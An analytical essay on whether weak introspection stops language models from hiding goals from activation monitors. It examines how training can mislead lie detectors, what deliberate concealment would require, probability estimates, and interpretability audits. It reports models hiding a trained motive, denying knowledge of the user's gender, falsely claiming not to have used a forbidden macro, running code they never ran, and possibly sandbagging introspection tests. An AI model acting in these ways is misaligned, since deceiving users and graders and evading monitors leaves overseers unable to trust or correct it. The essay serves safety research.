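There is decent evidence that models usually fail to introspect on their activations. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the ability as narrow, unreliable and dependent on the experimental setup. That dependence is a problem for the argument that weak introspection keeps a model from hiding a goal, because a safety limit has to hold in every setup, including those that researchers haven't tried. The argument also assumes that hiding requires introspective access, which is more plausible for some kinds of hiding than for others.

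### When training does the hiding

Optimization can produce activations that monitors misread. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that activation-based lie detectors did much worse on models trained to hide a behavior than on models only told to lie, with one detector falling to near chance.

A model can come to hide a goal without introspective access to its activations because training makes small changes to the weights that improve the results, and this doesn't depend on the model being able to report what its activations encode. If one of those changes also moves the representation of a goal away from the direction that an inspector reads, training still keeps the change.

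If hiding means only that the activations end up misleading an inspector, this refutes the claim that hiding requires introspective access. The refutation needs only that the process never uses such access, not that the models lacked it, which would be hard to show.

Training could produce a model that can hide a goal even if it lacks introspective access to its activations. Planned hiding is harder, because a model's weights normally stay fixed while it plans, and no training process tests changes for it. Introspective access would at least help a model plan how to hide the goal.

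The risk that a model learns through training to hide a goal depends on what the training rewards. A developer who keeps a monitor's readings out of the training signal removes one obvious pressure on the weights to change in ways that mislead the monitor. A test of the model's introspection can't show whether the developer has kept those readings out.

### Whether naming a concept is enough

Models told only the word "bread" could raise the reading for bread, so naming a concept is enough for crude control. But no experiment with instructions or scores has shown a model hiding a concept while using it.

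Knowing more about the readouts might not be enough, since describing them to the models helped little in Baldelli and colleagues' experiments. If models are limited mainly by how well they can change their activations, testing whether they notice injected concepts measures the wrong ability. They could then get better at hiding a goal without scoring higher on introspection tests.

A model that gave itself the instruction would need to know the name of what it wanted to hide, but it could learn this from its own written reasoning. In one example from Cooney and colleagues, a model with a hidden belief that the user was female wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user's gender and should deny this. It then told the user it had no information about their gender. Reading one's own text does not count as introspection by Lindsey's criteria, so a model could fail every concept injection trial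 and still know what it was trying to hide.

If a model writes its goal down in its reasoning, anyone who can see the reasoning can read the goal. A judge that read the models' reasoning was the best detector in the study, though partly because the researchers had chosen models whose hidden beliefs appeared there.

### What a planner would have to know

A model that planned to hide a goal from someone reading its activations might need several kinds of knowledge and ability. Researchers have measured some of them, often only indirectly:

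| What the model might need | Closest evidence so far |
|---|---|
| To know that someone may read its activations | Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes represents that it is being tested, which is not the same thing |
| To know what its goal is | Two models' reports of trained preferences had correlations of about 0.5 with their choices, before any practice at reporting |
| To notice when the goal is active | Opus 4.1 noticed and named about 20% of injected concepts |
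| To know how its activations encode the goal | Trained models could describe a direction that researchers gave them, but did not have to find it |
| To know what the inspector's tool reads | Descriptions of a readout gave little help |
| To change the reading while still pursuing the goal | No test of instructions or scores has measured this for a goal |
| To know whether the change worked | Words such as "damn" appeared when Claude failed to avoid a thought, but they have other possible explanations |

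The 20% figure concerns only one row, and hiding a goal may not require the ability in that row. A model that pursued its goal all the time wouldn't need to notice when the goal was active. The argument from weak introspection would be stronger if it used an ability that hiding clearly requires, such as changing the reading while still pursuing the goal. But that is a kind of activation control, and it might not require introspective access.

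There is still a good case that planning requires some self-knowledge. Cooney and colleagues suggest that the most dangerous forms of misalignment may require a model to be aware of its goal across many contexts, so that it can follow a coherent strategy without being caught. A model that starts each conversation with no memory of the others would have to recognize its goal again in each one. This is a reason to think the model must know what its goal is, but not that it must know which activations encode it.

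The same researchers think it is probably possible to train a model that has misaligned goals but isn't aware enough of them to report them, even if it is honest. Such a model could not plan to hide its goals, but it might not need to. Weak introspection would make such a model's goals harder to find, because the model would sincerely deny having them if asked, and even a perfect lie detector would not detect a lie.

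### Putting a number on the limit

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that hiding a goal does require identifying it. An inspector examines ten conversations, and the model has to identify the goal in each one to stay hidden. If it succeeds 20% of the time and the ten attempts are independent, the probability that it succeeds every time is

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001, or about 1 in 10 million.

Nearly all the strength of this apparent safety guarantee comes from assuming that the ten checks are independent. If the model instead always identifies a fifth of all concepts and never identifies the rest, its average success rate is still 20%. But it then passes all ten checks whenever its goal is one of the concepts it can identify, so for a concept picked at random, the probability of passing all ten is 20%.

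In general, let q be the model's success rate for a particular concept. The probability of n successes in a row is then

average of qⁿ over all concepts

which is at least (average of q)ⁿ and at most the average of q. For ten checks and an average of 20%, the answer can be anywhere from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 5. If the model identified a quarter of concepts 80% of the time and never identified the others, it would be 0.25 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 2.7%.

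The evidence suggests that whether a model detects an injection depends strongly on which concept is injected. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma 3 27B detected about 39% of injections overall, but detection rates for individual concepts ranged from 0% to 100%. If every concept had the same 39% chance, then with 100 trials per concept nearly all the rates would have fallen between about 24% and 54%. The researchers could also predict 44% of the variation in detection rates from the concept directions alone.

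Gemma detects "trees" 97% of the time, which would give it a 74% chance of detecting the concept ten times in a row. These figures are for detection, and identification is harder. Nobody has published comparable figures for each concept in Opus 4.1, though Lindsey also found that models noticed some concepts and missed others at the same strength. A real goal would also appear in varied contexts, which might make the attempts more independent than repeated trials of one prompt. The true figure probably lies between the two extremes, but there is little reason to put it near 1 in 10 million.

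The model may not need ten successes. If it could identify its goal once and keep a note of it for later conversations, one success in ten attempts would be enough. If the attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%, so hiding would look likely, not nearly impossible as it did when the model had to succeed every time. If success depended entirely on the concept, the probability would still be 20%.

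Better elicitation, meaning prompts or training that bring out more of what a model can do, weakens the limit further. The lower two rows of this table use the rates that Rivera and Africa measured in Qwen 2.5 32B after training:

| Success rate per check | Ten in a row, if independent | Ten in a row, if the concept decides |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Opus 4.1, noticing and naming) | 1 in 10 million | 20% |
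| 71.2% (trained Qwen, naming) | 3.3% | 71.2% |
| 95.5% (trained Qwen, noticing) | 63% | 95.5% |

Even if the attempts are independent, the trained model would be more than 300,000 times as likely as Opus 4.1 to name the goal ten times in a row. The models are different, so this doesn't show how much Opus 4.1 would improve, but it does show how much the limit depends on how researchers elicit the ability. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that other abilities could be hidden in a similar way, showing up in a model's probabilities or intermediate layers but not in its answers. They say that behavioral tests may not be enough to rule this out, but they don't claim that it is common.

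*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* adds the more speculative worry that a model might deliberately underperform on tests of introspection, and that the researchers' methods would not detect this. A model with something to hide would have a reason to underperform.

### How a goal differs from an injected word

A goal may be spread across many representations, unlike an injected word, which is a single direction that a researcher has chosen. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. This one motive led to dozens of odd behaviors, such as putting chocolate in recipes.

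The natural language autoencoder's descriptions differed by layer. Just before the middle of the network, they mentioned the flaws in reward models and sometimes named the fictional study where the model had learned about them. Two-thirds of the way through, they mentioned individual preferences but not the motive behind them. Similarly, another tool, which splits activations into separate features, found a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive.

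A goal might not correspond to any particular part of the activations. A chess program that searches through possible moves may reliably play to control the center even though no number in it represents that aim. The aim is a pattern in how the whole program works. An inspector looking for a "control the center" direction would not find one, even though the program isn't hiding anything.

A goal spread across many of a model's representations is harder for inspectors to find, but also harder for the model to hide deliberately. Lowering the reading for chocolate would leave traces of the motive in earlier layers, and perhaps traces of dozens of other preferences. To hide the motive from every tool, the model would have to alter all of these traces, and it probably wouldn't know about most of them.

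A model that stopped representing its goal might stop pursuing it. To hide the goal and still act on it, the model would have to encode it in a form that its later layers could use but the inspector's tool could not read. Training can reorganize a network in this way, but that is a much larger change than a model makes when it follows an instruction not to think about bread.

Some goals might be inactive most of the time, such as one tied to a backdoor that changes the model's behavior when a certain trigger appears. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model may be unable to state its trigger even when other tools can detect it. They speculate that their autoencoder might miss such information too, since it depends on putting activations into words. The part that writes the descriptions also starts out as a copy of the model under inspection. If they are right, a model's failure to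 report something could indicate that the autoencoder will miss it too. They add that this hasn't been an obstacle in their audits so far.

### What audits have found in activations

Audits with these autoencoders provide the best evidence that models don't automatically hide what they leave unsaid. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and that it could blackmail him. It chose not to, and in some cases it never mentioned suspecting a test. A description of its activations nonetheless included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

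Anthropic reports that descriptions showed suspicion of being tested in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, although Claude never expressed it there. The figure was 26% for a well-known set of programming problems and below 1% for real conversations that users had agreed to share for training. The researchers couldn't directly check what Claude believed, so they tested whether the measure changed when it should. It rose when they added a direction associated with being tested, and fell or stayed the same when they made prompts more realistic.

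These percentages are useful mainly for comparison. The researchers counted a response if the description of at least one of 50 randomly chosen tokens showed suspicion, so a different number of tokens would have given different percentages. In the blackmail test, the descriptions showed suspicion less often than Claude's own text did, apparently because the sample usually missed the short passage where Claude mentioned its suspicion.

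During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, which are shortcuts that run a stored series of commands. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. Descriptions of its activations showed reasoning about how to mislead the grader, but none of this reasoning appeared in its output. So a model can mislead someone who reads only its output even when its activations reveal the deception.

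This is encouraging, but nothing suggests that Claude was trying to hide its activations in any of these cases. Published audits also wouldn't include a goal that nobody managed to read. They show that unspoken content is often readable, but they don't establish that it would stay readable if a model tried to conceal it.

The investigation of the altered Haiku model gives a better idea of how often inspection fails. An AI agent with the autoencoder found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of its investigations, without access to the data that had created the motive. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading activations. Most investigations therefore failed even with the autoencoder, although the model, which had been trained to conceal the motive from users, had no known special ability to hide its activations.

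Inspectors can also try more than once. If ten investigations each had an independent 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 75%. The investigations might all fail for the same reason, though, and the developer would still have to recognize which of the ten reports was right.

### Who benefits from better introspection

If models could report accurately on themselves, auditors would have another source of evidence. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model to do this. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a second role, the observer, which answers questions about what the model does in its usual role as an assistant. They trained the observer on questions such as how the assistant would respond to a prompt, and checked its answers against what the assistant did. In one test, the assistant falsely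 claimed to have run code and repeated the claim when a user asked about it, but the observer correctly said it was false.

They compared several ways of detecting problems such as flattery, lying and cheating on tests. Each score below is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 0.5:

| Method | Average score |
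|---|---|
| Trained observer | 0.907 |
| Separate model reading the conversation | 0.828 |
| Tool that answers questions about activations | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |

Two larger models trained on the same questions scored only 0.684 and 0.647. This suggests that sharing the assistant's weights and activations gave the observer an advantage, though the researchers acknowledge that the observer may be predicting the assistant's behavior rather than reading its internal states.

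Training the observer also made the assistant easier to monitor. The average score for asking the assistant directly rose from 0.776 to 0.892, and the average score for every other existing method rose too. This suggests that better self-knowledge does not automatically make a model harder to inspect. But the assistant had no known goal to protect, and the experiments did not include models trained to have hidden objectives.

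Lindsey warns that the same ability could also help a model recognize and conceal misaligned objectives. He suggests that the main job of interpretability research might then shift from working out how models behave to building lie detectors that check models' self-reports.

Li, who argues for training models to introspect, imagines a user asking a model to stop using its internal representation of the user's gender, and the model changing its internal processing to comply. This would be a useful way to correct bias. But a model that could find and change a particular representation on request might also be able to do so for its own reasons, and that ability would be much closer to hiding a goal than noticing an injected word is.

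*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) already trains models to report low-level signals, such as the activity of their own neurons, so that the reports depend on the signals themselves. Such reports would help an auditor check a model's explanations. They are also closer to knowledge of the encoding than anything concept injection tests. This knowledge alone would not let a model change its activations, so the risk of it hiding a goal depends on whether activation control improves too.

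How developers use the reports may matter as much as the reports' accuracy. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* recommends against using the observer's answers to train the assistant, because this could teach the assistant to evade the observer. The assistant would not need to introspect to learn this, since training would reinforce whatever changes helped it evade the observer.
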